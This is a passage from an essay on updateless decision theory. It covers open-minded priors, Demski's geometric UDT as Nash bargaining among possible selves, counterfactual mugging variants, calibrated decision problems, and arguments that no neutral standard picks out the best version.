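Pettigrew also discusses an objection to changing one's probabilities without new evidence. Suppose someone gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.2 and later, having learned nothing, 0.8. Measured by squared error, her two estimates have a total inaccuracy of 0.68 whether or not it rains. If she had said 0.5 both times, the total would have been 0.5. Pettigrew answers that by the later time, she can no longer choose to have said 0.5 at both. This answer is natural for an updateful person but awkward for an updateless agent, which does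 not accept the same excuse for refusing Omega once the coin has landed. An open-minded agent needs a different defence. It can say that no earlier self could have chosen the better policy, because that self had not conceived of the relevant possibility. This defence works for new possibilities, but it is less convincing when the agent has merely changed its mind about how to set priors.

### Keeping evidence out

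Open-minded updatelessness also depends on distinguishing awareness growth from evidence, but the two usually arrive together. For example, Alice thought of crazy predictors because she saw a predictor go straight.

Suppose she keeps dividing probability equally among the types of opponent she can think of, and thinks of a new type only when she meets it. After she meets one kind of crazy predictor, her revised prior gives crazy predictors a total probability of 1/2. After a second kind the total is 2/3, and after a third it is 3/4. She never updates on how often she has met them, but her prior grows more like that of someone who did. A better rule than equal division might avoid this, but the definition of an open-minded prior does not prevent it.

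*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) shows that an ordinary Bayesian learner who keeps adding hypotheses can fail to settle on the truth even after adding the true one. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. After ten tosses, somebody proposes a hypothesis that fits all ten results perfectly and predicts tails next. If the learner decides this hypothesis should have had a prior of 1/200, the perfect fit typically raises its probability above 1/10. If such proposals never stop, the learner may keep overestimating the chance of tails. Sterkenburg and de Heide prevent this by giving a new hypothesis no credit for fitting old data and by limiting the total prior probability that later hypotheses can receive.

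An updateless agent faces a version of this problem because its best policy responds to evidence, even though its prior does not. The policy may change whenever the agent thinks of a new world that fits everything it has seen and retroactively gives that world a little weight. The same remedy might help, but the agent would still have to decide how much weight to give each new world. Setting aside some probability at the start for "something I have not thought of" would make Alice more cautious about committing, but she would still have to decide how much of that probability to give to crazy predictors.

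The distinction is even harder to maintain in mathematics. An agent can first think of a statement while proving it, and then has to work out what probability it should have given the statement before it had thought of it or proved it. Macé and colleagues leave uncertainty about mathematics aside.

### What is left to choose

Open-mindedness makes an agent's behaviour depend less on which possibilities it happened to have thought of when it became updateless. Two agents might become updateless with the same evidence when only one has thought of crazy predictors. If they are open-minded, they will act alike once both have thought of them, provided they use the same principles to set priors and have not already acted differently. The difference between them would be permanent if they were closed-minded.

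Revising the prior when new possibilities appear does not resolve Ann and Ben's disagreement about paying Omega, which arises because she committed before Wednesday's toss and he committed after learning the result. Ben could always conceive of the coin landing heads, so he has no new possibility to become aware of, and his time 0 is still Friday. To pay, he would need a better principle for setting priors, such as one that excludes the results of past coin tosses. An open-minded agent could accept that principle if it heard a good argument for it, but it could equally hear a good argument against it.

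One of Demski's readers doubted that any such revision is safe in general, because somebody might punish an agent for reconsidering anything, including which beliefs it endorses. Demski was willing to assume that this doesn't happen when proving theorems, as long as the resulting theory behaved fairly sensibly when the assumption failed. He also hoped that an agent could get some of the benefits of both approaches, for instance by paying on the same coin a limited number of times. The reader replied that each time the agent decides whether to pay, it still either responds to what it has learned or does not.

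So an open-minded agent still needs a time 0, principles for setting priors, and a view about which discoveries may change them. Pettigrew notes that people who think rationality permits only one set of probabilities can respond to awareness growth by adopting that set. Everyone else can use open-mindedness to correct a starting prior they have come to think mistaken. As with ur-priors, though, two people who do this with equal care may still treat Omega differently.

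## Treating the choice as a bargain among possible selves

Ordinary UDT will accept any loss in one possible world if the gains in other worlds are large enough to raise the average. This is why the AI in Demski's puppies-and-rainbows example makes only rainbows, even after it learns that humans love puppies. Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor suggested a different approach, which Demski takes up in *In defense of open minded UDT*. The agent treats its possible worlds as parties to a negotiation and looks for a policy that all its possible selves could accept.

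*Geometric UDT* turns this into a rule. The agent first divides the worlds in its starting prior into groups, which Demski calls hypotheses. Within each group, it calculates a policy's expected utility in the usual way, by averaging over the worlds. It then subtracts a baseline, which is what the group would get if the agent simply followed an updateful theory. Finally, it multiplies the groups' gains together. If *Hᵢ* is a group and *b* is the updateful policy, the agent adopts

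> the policy π that maximizes ∏ᵢ (E₀[*U* | *Hᵢ*, π] − E₀[*U* | *Hᵢ*, *b*]).

This is the Nash bargaining solution, with groups of worlds in place of people. According to *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, two bargaining agents each begin by working out their baseline, the best outcome they could get alone. Multiplying their gains over these baselines then disfavours agreements that leave either agent with very little. For example, gains of 5 and 5 multiply to 25, while gains of 9 and 1 multiply to only 9. One of Demski's readers pointed out that two losses also multiply to a positive number, so the agent must consider only policies that leave no group below its baseline.

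Suppose the AI divides the worlds into those where humans value rainbows and those where they value puppies, and that each group's values concern both kinds of world. An updateful AI makes whatever humans value, which is worth 100 to the first group and 90 to the second. Always making rainbows would be worth nothing to the second group, so the rule excludes it. No policy can improve on the baseline for both groups, because more rainbows in either kind of world mean fewer puppies. The AI therefore cannot neglect the correct values altogether. But it could make puppies where humans value rainbows and rainbows where they value puppies, since that is also worth 100 and 90.

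Demski told a reader that Geometric UDT is better by our true values, whatever they are. It does at least as well as the updateful policy by either set of values. But it can do worse than other policies. If humans in fact value rainbows, always making rainbows would be worth twice as much.

### Counterfactual mugging under two divisions

If the agent puts all possible worlds in one group, there is only one gain to maximize. The agent then makes the same choice under geometric UDT as under ordinary UDT, which is to pay.

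Suppose the agent puts heads in one group and tails in another. An updateful agent refuses to pay Omega, so each group's baseline is zero. Paying would leave the heads group $10,000 above its baseline but the tails group $100 below, so the agent refuses. The self that sees heads has nothing to offer the self that sees tails. The agent would refuse even if heads had a probability of 99%.

The answer changes if Omega adds a second mugging on the same coin flip with the sides reversed, asking for $100 on heads and paying $10,000 on tails if the agent would have paid on heads. We assume that an updateful agent refuses both requests.

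| Policy | Heads group | Tails group |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both requests | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay on both | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |

The agent pays whichever way the coin lands, as the agent with the earliest prior did in the histories North and South. Each self can offer the other something, and both benefit. This holds for any starting prior that allows both results, so agents that disagree about the odds can still agree on what to do.

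A less equal pair of muggings shows how the bargain can change the terms of a deal. Suppose the second mugging still costs $100 on heads but pays only $99 on tails. Suppose also that the agent may randomize and that Omega scales each reward by the agent's chance of paying. An agent following ordinary UDT with even odds accepts the first mugging, declines the second, and expects to gain $4,950.

An agent that separates heads from tails cannot do this, because the tails group would lose. Its only way to compensate that group is to accept the second mugging, even though it turns $100 into $99. If it then always paid on tails, the tails group would still be $1 behind. When it pays on tails with probability *x*, the product of the gains is

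> ($10,000*x* − $100) × ($99 − $100*x*),

which is largest at *x* = 1/2. The heads group gains $4,900 and the tails group $49. At even odds the average is about $2,475, half of what ordinary UDT would achieve.

Demski relates this result to ordinary UDT through a theorem about *Pareto-optimal* policies, meaning policies for which no alternative would help one group without harming another. Any such policy maximizes expected utility under some prior, which he calls the *fair* prior, as opposed to the *honest* prior that expresses what the agent believes. In the unequal pair, the fair prior gives heads a probability of 1/101, because the expected gain from the $10,000 then equals the expected loss from the $100. But an agent that used only this prior would be indifferent about paying on tails, so it would also have to remember the bargain to pay exactly half the time.

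### How finely to divide the worlds

The naturalism section of *Coherent Care* gives a reason for dividing worlds into groups. Demski observes that the parts of an animal mostly serve shared purposes. A shark's skin helps it swim, and its heart pumps its blood. Good advice to an agent should likewise not set its decisions against one another. Whether two decisions conflict depends on what the agent cares about, which the agent may be uncertain about. Demski proposes that the division represent this uncertainty, and that the agent's policy be Pareto-optimal among the groups.

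The bargain is ordinary UDT if all the possible selves form one group. Demski thinks the correct behaviour becomes completely updateful when they are divided finely enough. An agent may refuse to pay Omega because it wants money in the real world, and in that case its earlier uncertainty about what it cared about included the coin's result. He says he has not completely worked out this picture and is unsure of the details.

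The effect is easiest to see with two fair coins, one tossed on Monday and one on Tuesday, each with its own mugging at the usual stakes. Suppose the agent strikes a separate bargain over each mugging, using the updateful baseline.

| How the agent groups the four possible worlds | Monday's mugging | Tuesday's mugging |
|---|---|---|
| All together | pays | pays |
| By Monday's result | refuses | pays |
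| By Tuesday's result | pays | refuses |
| Each world separately | refuses | refuses |

The rows match the four commitments in Soto's lattice for two facts. An agent that groups worlds by Monday's result acts as if it had updated on Monday's coin but not on Tuesday's. The division therefore measures how updateless the agent is, but this measure, like the lattice, is only a partial order.

The match depends on keeping the bargains separate. Suppose the agent groups worlds by Monday's result but bargains over both muggings at once. Paying only on Tuesday gains each group $4,950. Paying on both days gains the Monday-heads group $14,950 and the Monday-tails group $4,850, which makes the product of the two groups' gains almost three times as large. The agent therefore pays on Monday too, because the tails group's profit from Tuesday more than covers its loss on Monday.

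*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) discusses the same difficulty for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and treats the theories as bargainers. Bargaining over everything at once allows more compromises, but it is impractical and may depend heavily on which future problems the person expects.

Even an agent that uses the finest division, with every world in its own group, does not always behave updatefully. In the equal pair of muggings, refusing both requests is not Pareto-optimal, since both groups would gain $9,900 if the agent paid. The agent still sets evidence aside when doing so benefits all its possible selves, and it behaves updatefully only when they have no profitable deal to make.

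### Whom to follow

Vladimir Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, reaches the idea of bargaining in a different way. An agent that forgets something becomes a more ignorant agent, but it can also keep its knowledge and do what that more ignorant agent would advise. Deciding how much to forget then becomes deciding which agent to follow. Several possible selves can follow the same ignorant agent, and if they do, their actions will be coordinated.

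Nesov allows that this agent could embody a moral principle, or what two strangers know about each other, rather than being anybody's earlier self. It has to know little enough for everyone involved to share its standpoint, but enough to reach a decision in time. The right amount of knowledge therefore depends on whom the agent is trying to coordinate with. A person could follow an agent that knows very little when dealing with Omega and a well-informed one when dealing with a neighbour.

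Before committing to anything, Ben learned that the coin fell tails. On this view, he could still follow an adviser who does not know how it fell, but it is hard to say why he should. Nesov thinks one should choose an adviser for its nature, before looking at the policy it recommends. But if Ben uses everything he knows to judge the adviser, he can already predict that following it will cost him $100. If he ignores the result of the toss, he has set evidence aside before choosing whom to follow.

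Nesov also considers an AI that learns its goals from its surroundings. A more ignorant version of this AI doesn't know which goals its better-informed versions will adopt, so it has to find terms that suit the whole coalition of versions still willing to listen to it. A version that gets too little can leave, and Nesov suggests that this sets a natural limit on updatelessness.

In a single mugging, the version that sees tails would leave the coalition rather than pay. In the equal pair, staying is worth $9,900 to each version, as long as neither can leave after seeing the coin. If they could, each would keep its $100, and Omega would foresee this and pay neither. Which versions the coalition includes therefore depends on what they know when they decide whether to stay.

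A commenter on *In defense of open minded UDT* expects an agent to coordinate more easily with versions of itself that resemble it. Groups of similar selves would make local commitments, and these groups should then coordinate with one another. The agent would not need to find one adviser for every possible self, but the groups would still have to agree on terms.

### Who sets the terms?

When people negotiate, the baseline is what will happen if they fail to agree. Moral theories do not literally negotiate, so, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out, there is no obvious fact about what would happen if they failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several possible baselines, including the worst available outcome for each party and a lottery to decide which party dictates the choice. An agent's possible selves have no obvious baseline either, and the choice of baseline affects whether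 the agent pays Omega.

Suppose the agent groups its possible selves by heads and tails in a single mugging and may pay with any probability *x*. With the updateful baseline, it never pays. If the baseline is instead the worst outcome for each group, heads starts at $0 and tails at −$100. The product of their gains is $10,000*x* × ($100 − $100*x*), which is largest when *x* = 1/2, so the agent pays half the time. A lottery with even odds between the two groups gives the same result.

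The result of Demski's first calculation depends on the baseline in a similar way. *In defense of open minded UDT* describes an agent that starts with $500 and faces five requests based on one coin. With a baseline of $0, the agent maximizes the product of its final wealth on heads and on tails, and it pays twice. If the baseline were the $500 that an updateful agent keeps, the agent would never pay.

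Demski prefers the updateful baseline because it guarantees that the correct values fare at least as well as they would if people had built an updateful AI. This is a sensible safeguard for someone worried that an AI might learn human values and then ignore them. In counterfactual mugging, though, using this baseline means assuming that the self that sees tails is entitled to keep its $100, which supporters of ordinary UDT deny.

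Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward agents for behaving updatefully, also creates a problem for the updateful baseline. Demski hoped that a fair prior might give such greedy worlds little influence. But suppose the agent puts Lizard World in one group and Earth, with both results of Omega's coin, in another. The updateful policy already earns the lizards' reward. If the agent pays Omega, the Earth group gains $4,950, but the Lizard World group falls below its baseline. The agent must therefore refuse, however improbable Lizard World is, whereas an agent following ordinary UDT would pay if that world were improbable enough. To avoid having to refuse, the agent would have to put Lizard World in the same group as Earth or choose another baseline.

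The result also depends on the bargaining rule. Demski says he chose Nash's mostly out of habit. In the unequal pair of muggings, the agent pays on tails half the time under Nash's rule. It pays about 2% of the time under a rule that gives both groups the same dollar gain, and 99% of the time under one that maximizes the total without leaving either group worse off.

Nash's rule does not require a common unit for the parties' gains. This is useful when comparing puppies with rainbows, or one moral theory with another. It is less clearly an advantage when the two selves value money equally and can compare their gains in dollars.

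Irrelevant subdivisions can also change the result. Suppose the agent splits the heads group by whether it is raining somewhere, which affects nobody's payoff. The heads gain now enters the product twice, so the agent pays on tails about 66% of the time in the unequal pair instead of 50%. Demski suggests raising each group's gain to the power of its probability. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that this works for identical groups because two factors raised to the power 1/4 combine into one raised to the power 1/2. The adjustment does not settle whether heads and tails should be in separate groups.

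*Geometric UDT* raises another problem. Suppose the agent might want to build as many statues as possible, or as few as possible, and it adds a group for each possibility. In the equal pair of muggings, paying does not affect the number of statues, so both new groups gain zero. The product is then zero whether the agent pays or refuses, and the rule no longer recommends the deal. The rule could break such ties in favour of a policy that helps some groups and harms none.

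That repair fails if every set of values in the prior has an exact opposite, because any policy that helps one group would harm another. Demski expects such opposites to be common with machine learning. He suggests looking for a Pareto-optimal policy for a "winning coalition" that very probably includes human values, but someone still has to decide which values to include.

These choices are easier to defend than a prior when every reasonable division and baseline leads to the same deal. The equal pair of muggings comes close to this, because both selves gain a lot and the exact odds don't matter. In the single mugging, the agent must decide whether heads and tails belong in the same group, which is nearly the same as deciding whether to un-update on the coin. The agent also still needs an honest prior to calculate averages within groups. Ben's prior was fixed after the toss and contains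 no heads worlds, so he has no heads self to bargain with.

Research on moral uncertainty has not settled whether bargaining is better than averaging. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining was worse than at least one way of maximizing expected moral value. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they leave the question open.

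### Keeping the bargain

Geometric UDT can be reflectively stable for much the same reason as UDT 1.1, provided the agent judges a proposed rewrite by the same groups, baseline and product. This requires the fairness assumption that Demski and colleagues used in their tiling theorems.

The agent must also keep the original terms of the bargain. Suppose it recalculates the bargain in the unequal pair after seeing tails. Its beliefs now rule out heads, so it sees no reason to pay. Omega can foresee this, so the heads group loses the reward it bargained for. Before the toss, the agent would want to prevent itself from recalculating. An agent that revises its groups as it learns more about its values may therefore want to rewrite itself, as an updateful agent does.

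Fixing the terms makes the agent stable under many ways of dividing it into groups. In a single mugging, an agent with one group would spend up to $4,950 to avoid becoming an agent that separates heads from tails. An agent with two groups would decline to merge them, because the merged agent would pay Omega, leaving the tails group $100 below its baseline.

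## By what standard one version could be called best

The two bargaining agents in the single mugging would each decline to become the other, so a person choosing between them needs some outside standard. The natural standard is performance, and supporters of updatelessness often argue that agents that pay Omega end up richer on average than agents that refuse. But calculating an average requires probabilities, and the versions of UDT differ in which probabilities they use.

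Take two updateless agents with different starting priors. Write E₁ and E₂ for expectation under each prior, and π₁ and π₂ for the policies the agents follow. Each policy is by definition the best under its own prior, so

> E₁[*U* | π₁] ≥ E₁[*U* | π₂] and E₂[*U* | π₂] ≥ E₂[*U* | π₁].

Each updateless agent comes out best when expected utility is calculated from its own prior, so "the agent that gets the most utility" doesn't identify a best version until someone picks a prior. Scoring agents by their own priors can't rank one updateless agent above another, though it can still count against an updateful agent, which expects before a counterfactual mugging to do worse than it could.

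Scoring everyone by the real chances instead would mean choosing a day, which is what Ann and Ben disagree about. Omega's coin had an even chance of landing heads on Tuesday, when Ann committed, but no chance by Friday, when Ben committed, because it had already landed tails. If Omega uses a digit of pi, the chance of an odd digit was always either zero or one.

Counting actual winnings doesn't help much either, because refusers are richer if the coin landed tails and payers are richer if it landed heads. Payers would win a tournament with thousands of separate tosses, but only because we had filled it with muggings by Omega. If No-mega, who rewards people for refusing Omega, turned up in more than a third of the encounters, refusers would win. Whoever designs the tournament has to decide how often each problem occurs, and those frequencies act as a prior.

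### Measures with a theory built in

In a 2024 essay, Soto denies that any objective measure of performance exists, citing an argument by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. Oesterheld observes that even for a single problem, there is no agreed way to tell whether one theory did better than another. He suspects that settling on a measure is about as hard as settling on a theory, because it is fairly easy to match each plausible measure with a plausible theory.

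Newcomb's problem shows how each measure favours the theory that compares acts in the same way. If we compare people's average winnings, those who take one box do better than those who take both, with $990,000 against $11,000, but this compares acts by what they are evidence for, as EDT does. If we instead hold the contents of the closed box fixed and ask what each person would have received by choosing differently, taking both boxes wins by $1,000, but this is how CDT compares acts. In counterfactual mugging, comparing policies before the toss favours the updateless agent, and comparing acts after it favours the updateful one. Oesterheld's argument doesn't prove that a neutral measure is impossible, but it puts the burden on anyone who proposes one to show that their measure doesn't presuppose the theory it favours.

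Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes a serious attempt. He imagines a policy-maker who can impose a decision theory on a whole population, perhaps through education, and asks which theory would lead to the highest average utility. In Newcomb's problem the answer depends on how the predictor works. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that she predicts two-boxing. CDT does better if

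> Δ < *x*/*z*,

where *x* is the small sum and *z* the large one. With $1,000 and $1,000,000 at stake, Δ must be below 0.1 percentage points. If the predictor goes only by age, sex and education, changing people's decision theory does not affect her forecast, so Δ is zero and CDT wins. If she can also read their body language or neural activity, Δ may be large, and then EDT wins.

Sjölander acknowledges that the right measure depends on one's perspective, and he adopts the policy-maker's. His measure is useful for comparing CDT with EDT, because once we know how the predictor works, we can calculate how well each theory does. But we could not use it to choose a starting prior, because the policy-maker has to choose a population first, and the result depends on that choice. Suppose the policy-maker wants to know whether people should pay Omega. Teaching them to pay earns them an average of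 $4,950 each if the population is everyone for whom Omega is about to toss a coin, but costs them $100 each if it is everyone whose coin has landed tails.

### Advice, design and nature

In *Coherent Care*, Demski tries to improve the comparison by asking what a decision problem is. He distinguishes three ways of thinking about decision theory. On the *advice* stance, it is the study of good advice on any subject, and a theory succeeds if it gives the best advice across the widest variety of problems. On the *design* stance, it is about building procedures that choose well. On the *naturalist* stance, it tries to explain the agency we observe in the world, and we should judge it by how much it helps us understand.

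Someone who takes the advice stance typically describes a problem as what Demski calls a *decision-point*, which consists of the agent's subjective state and a set of available acts. The subjective state is the agent's probabilities and utilities, plus causal information if the adviser follows CDT. The adviser takes this state as given and recommends an act.

Demski thinks this leaves out something important, which he illustrates with the Smoking Lesion. In this case, a genetic lesion causes cancer and makes people more likely to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. CDT recommends smoking to anyone who enjoys it. Suppose that 20% of people have the lesion, and that 90% of them smoke, compared with 10% of everyone else. About 69% of smokers then have the lesion. But if everyone followed CDT and enjoyed smoking, everyone would smoke, and only 20% of smokers would have the lesion. A CDT agent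 that knows how it chooses can't consistently believe that the 69% figure applies to people like itself. The decision-point doesn't show this problem, because its probabilities are coherent.

He therefore defines a *decision procedure* as a function from decision-points to acts, and a *decision problem* as a function, possibly a random one, from decision procedures to worlds. Running a problem with a given procedure shows what happens and how much utility results. The problem can call the procedure at one or more decision-points, including imaginary ones, and use the answers. It has no access to the procedure's source code, so it can't reward or punish an agent for how the agent reaches its choices. A good procedure achieves high expected utility across a broad range of problems.

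This definition lets us check whether the beliefs supplied to a procedure match what happens when that procedure is in use. If they match, Demski calls the problem *calibrated* for that procedure. He considers it unfair to misdescribe a problem to an agent and then criticize its choice. David Lewis, a defender of CDT, wanted decision theory to also help partly rational agents, including those with poor self-knowledge. Demski thinks this aim is natural for someone advising agents but not for someone designing them, who has no reason to build in flaws.

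### Two ways to be calibrated

Demski offers two definitions. Both treat a problem as a series of steps in which the procedure receives an observation each time it is called and has no other memory.

*Observation calibration* requires the probabilities supplied with an observation to equal the true probabilities given that the observed event occurs. The true probabilities are those of the worlds the problem produces when this procedure is used. If the event never occurs, the condition imposes no constraint.

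*Subjective-state calibration* requires the probabilities in a state of belief to match how often the corresponding claims are true across all runs of the problem in which the procedure receives that state. A run counts even if the procedure is called only in a predictor's imagination.

The definitions differ in Transparent Newcomb, the version of the problem in which the agent can see inside both boxes. Omega asks what the agent would do on seeing the large box full, and fills it if the agent would then leave the small one. (Demski's commentary sometimes has the agent see an empty box, but under this rule the response to a full box is what matters.) Suppose Omega asks the procedure this question in every run and misreads the answer 1% of the time. The boxes hold the usual sums, and any agent that finds the large box empty takes the $1,000.

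| | Leaves the small box if the large one is full | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the large box is full | 99% | 1% |
| Average winnings | $990,010 | $11,000 |
| Chance the box is full, given that it is full | 100% | 100% |
| Chance the box is full, given that the procedure receives the belief that it is | 99% | 1% |

The problem is observation-calibrated for both procedures because the third row is trivial. We can therefore compare their average winnings, and the updateless choice, leaving the small box, wins far more.

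With a perfect predictor, an agent that takes both boxes would never see a full one, and would leave with just $1,000. Demski's definition counts this against the agent because it assesses the whole problem. Someone who looked only at decision-points might find no mistake, since the agent never has to choose with a full box in front of it. Demski generally thinks it counts in favour of a procedure if one can't consistently put it into a troublesome case, but he allows for exceptions.

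The fourth row shows that the problem is not subjective-state calibrated. In every run, the procedure receives the belief that the box is certainly full, because Omega always asks about that case. For an agent that takes both boxes, this belief is false 99% of the time. To make the problem calibrated, Omega must supply a weaker belief, such as "the large box appears to be full", with accurate odds that the box is full.

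An updateful agent can then suspect, as it might in counterfactual mugging, that it exists only in Omega's imagination. If an agent that takes both boxes plays 100 times, Omega imagines it facing a full box 100 times, and it really faces one about once. If it gives each of these occasions equal weight, it should be about 99% confident that it is imaginary. If it is imaginary, leaving the small box would raise the chance that Omega fills the large one from 1% to 99%, which is worth about $980,000 to the real agent. If it is real, leaving the small box costs only $1,000. Even a CDT agent should therefore leave the small box, if it cares about the real agent's money.

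Subjective-state calibration favours updateful theories because it gives them the information they need to do well and excludes the cases that usually motivate updatelessness, in which Omega imagines an agent that is certain of something false. One disadvantage, according to Demski, is that this definition has to take a position on how agents should count the observers they might be. It can also change what an agent ought to believe when Omega imagines something but never acts on it.

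Demski leans towards observation calibration because it appears more general. A technique called superconditioning can represent almost any change of belief as an ordinary Bayesian update in a larger space of possibilities, so nearly every problem that meets the subjective-state condition can be rewritten to meet observation calibration. Translating in the opposite direction seems to require limiting what predictors can do. Demski admits he could come to see the two conditions as equally general. An updateful theorist can also resist the argument from generality, because the additional problems are those in which an imagined agent receives false information, and Demski himself objected to misinforming agents.

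Observation calibration is not obviously neutral between CDT and EDT either. It assigns a probability of zero to any act the agent will not perform, and the value of such an act is undefined in EDT. Demski considers having the agent perform every act with some tiny probability, or exempting acts from the calibration requirement. Either change would work, but the test can't be applied to EDT without some such adjustment.

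### The prior the problem does not supply

If we accept observation calibration and judge procedures by their average results, UDT yields an optimal procedure for each calibrated problem. Demski concedes that it doesn't yield a single procedure that is optimal for all of them.

No procedure can be optimal in every observation-calibrated problem, as two versions of counterfactual mugging show. The first begins with the toss of a fair coin, and the second begins just after a fair coin has landed tails. When Omega asks for $100, the procedure receives the same beliefs in both: the coin was fair, it landed tails, and Omega wants the money. These beliefs are accurate in both problems, so both are observation-calibrated. Because a procedure's only input is the decision-point, it must make the same choice in both. Paying is better by $4,950 in the first problem and refusing is better by $100 in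 the second, so neither choice is optimal in both.

Saying that the second problem starts too late already takes a position on how far an agent should un-update, and calibration doesn't support that position. Demski acknowledges that his decision problems are imagined, even though they contain objective probabilities. A theorist who specifies where a problem begins is choosing the agent's starting prior.

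CDT and EDT need no such choice, but they are optimal in fewer observation-calibrated problems. Demski thinks having to supply a prior is a minor drawback for agents that already have one, as in many Bayesian models, but a major one for agents whose conception of what is possible changes. If the subjective state included the starting prior as well as the current beliefs, the procedure could distinguish the two muggings, but only because someone had specified a different prior for each.

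Calibration also assumes that agents understand their situation, which real agents often don't. Demski would drop calibration only if a guarantee about learning replaced it, like the conditions he proposed for agents facing endless muggings.

The naturalist stance does not supply the missing prior. Demski uses his principle that an agent's decisions should not conflict to argue against assessing policies and acts simply as separate things. But Ann's decisions all serve the purpose of earning money whichever way the coin falls, and Ben's all serve the purpose of earning it in the world where he lives. An observer could understand both as coherent agents, and would have no reason to call one a better example of agency than the other.

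### If no fact settles the matter

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* argues that there is no fact about which decision theory is best. People can debate the question, but the debate is more like one about the best programming language than one about the chemical structure of benzene. According to the essay, "better" seems to have a clear meaning only because the different ways of making it precise agree in everyday life. They give different answers in cases like Newcomb's problem.

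The essay lists eight of these ways. We might suppose that a miracle overrides the agent's programming at the moment of choice, in which case the prediction need no longer be accurate and taking both boxes is better. We might compare people who in fact make each choice, in which case those who take one box do better. Or we might imagine the miracle happening when the agent's make-up is first determined, ask which theory an agent does best by adopting, or ask how a programmer should write the agent. Even these last questions can have different answers if demons punish people for adopting a particular theory, or for having programmers who adopted it. The essay maintains that there is nothing left to argue about once we have said exactly which question we mean.

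Although the essay is mainly about CDT and EDT, its argument also applies to the updateless spectrum, because several of its questions differ in when the agent is changed. In counterfactual mugging, a miracle that changes the agent after the coin has landed tails should make it refuse to pay. A miracle before the toss and Omega's prediction should make it pay. A miracle at the agent's creation should make it follow whatever policy looked best then. Each version of UDT gives the right answer to one of these questions, and none of them is obviously what "which version is best?" means.

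A reader replied by comparing decision theory to chemistry. Before people knew about elements and molecules, they had many ways of thinking about materials, each useful for something, and they might have thought none was best. Then modern chemistry proved vastly more useful than any of them. The reader said decision theory had made similar advances, such as probability theory and the Nash equilibrium, and expected more. Another reader answered that the comparison works only if the aim is to make useful agents, and most debates about decision theory seem to be about what is rational in itself. The first reader is right that today's confusion doesn't prove there is nothing to discover. But even if a discovery helped people build agents, they would still have to decide what they wanted the agents to do, including whether to pay for the sake of a branch that never happened.

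DiGiovanni and Clifton reach a related conclusion in *Winning isn't enough* without relying on anti-realism. They examine several meanings of "winning" and find that none narrows the choice of prior much. One is avoiding strategies that are certain to turn out worse than some alternative. At most, this requires an agent to act *as if* it had some prior and some utility function, and very many priors meet that requirement. Another is doing well in the long run, after trying many strategies and keeping the best. This is little help to an agent whose mistakes may be irreversible or that can't observe the outcomes it ultimately cares about.

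Past success is not enough either, because one also needs a reason to expect the future to be similar. Records of a thousand muggings might show that payers earned more on average. Ben can accept this and still refuse to pay, since he knows his coin landed tails and has no reason to treat it as a random draw from the records. The original dispute is about whether he should treat it that way.

DiGiovanni and Clifton conclude that people also need principles they accept for reasons other than performance, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses. They don't think this requires a mind-independent truth about which principles are correct. In ethics, someone who doubts that there are moral facts can still reflect on her principles, notice that two of them conflict, and change her mind, rather than treat them as preferences she just happens to have. People can think about decision theory in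 the same way.

On this view, choosing a version of UDT is partly a practical decision. Someone who builds an agent on Tuesday to earn money from Wednesday's toss should build one that pays. Someone advising Ben on Friday about how to have the most money next year should tell him to refuse. These two people are answering different questions, so their answers don't conflict, though either can make mistakes, for example by misjudging how Omega makes its predictions.

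Where the purpose doesn't settle the choice, it depends on what one is willing to endorse. A person might decide that when she happened to learn something should not affect whom she cooperates with, and so set aside much of what she knows. She might also decide that she cares only about the people who actually exist, and keep what she knows. Under anti-realism, she can give reasons for either principle and criticize other people's, but she can't say that someone who reflected carefully and chose differently has the facts wrong.
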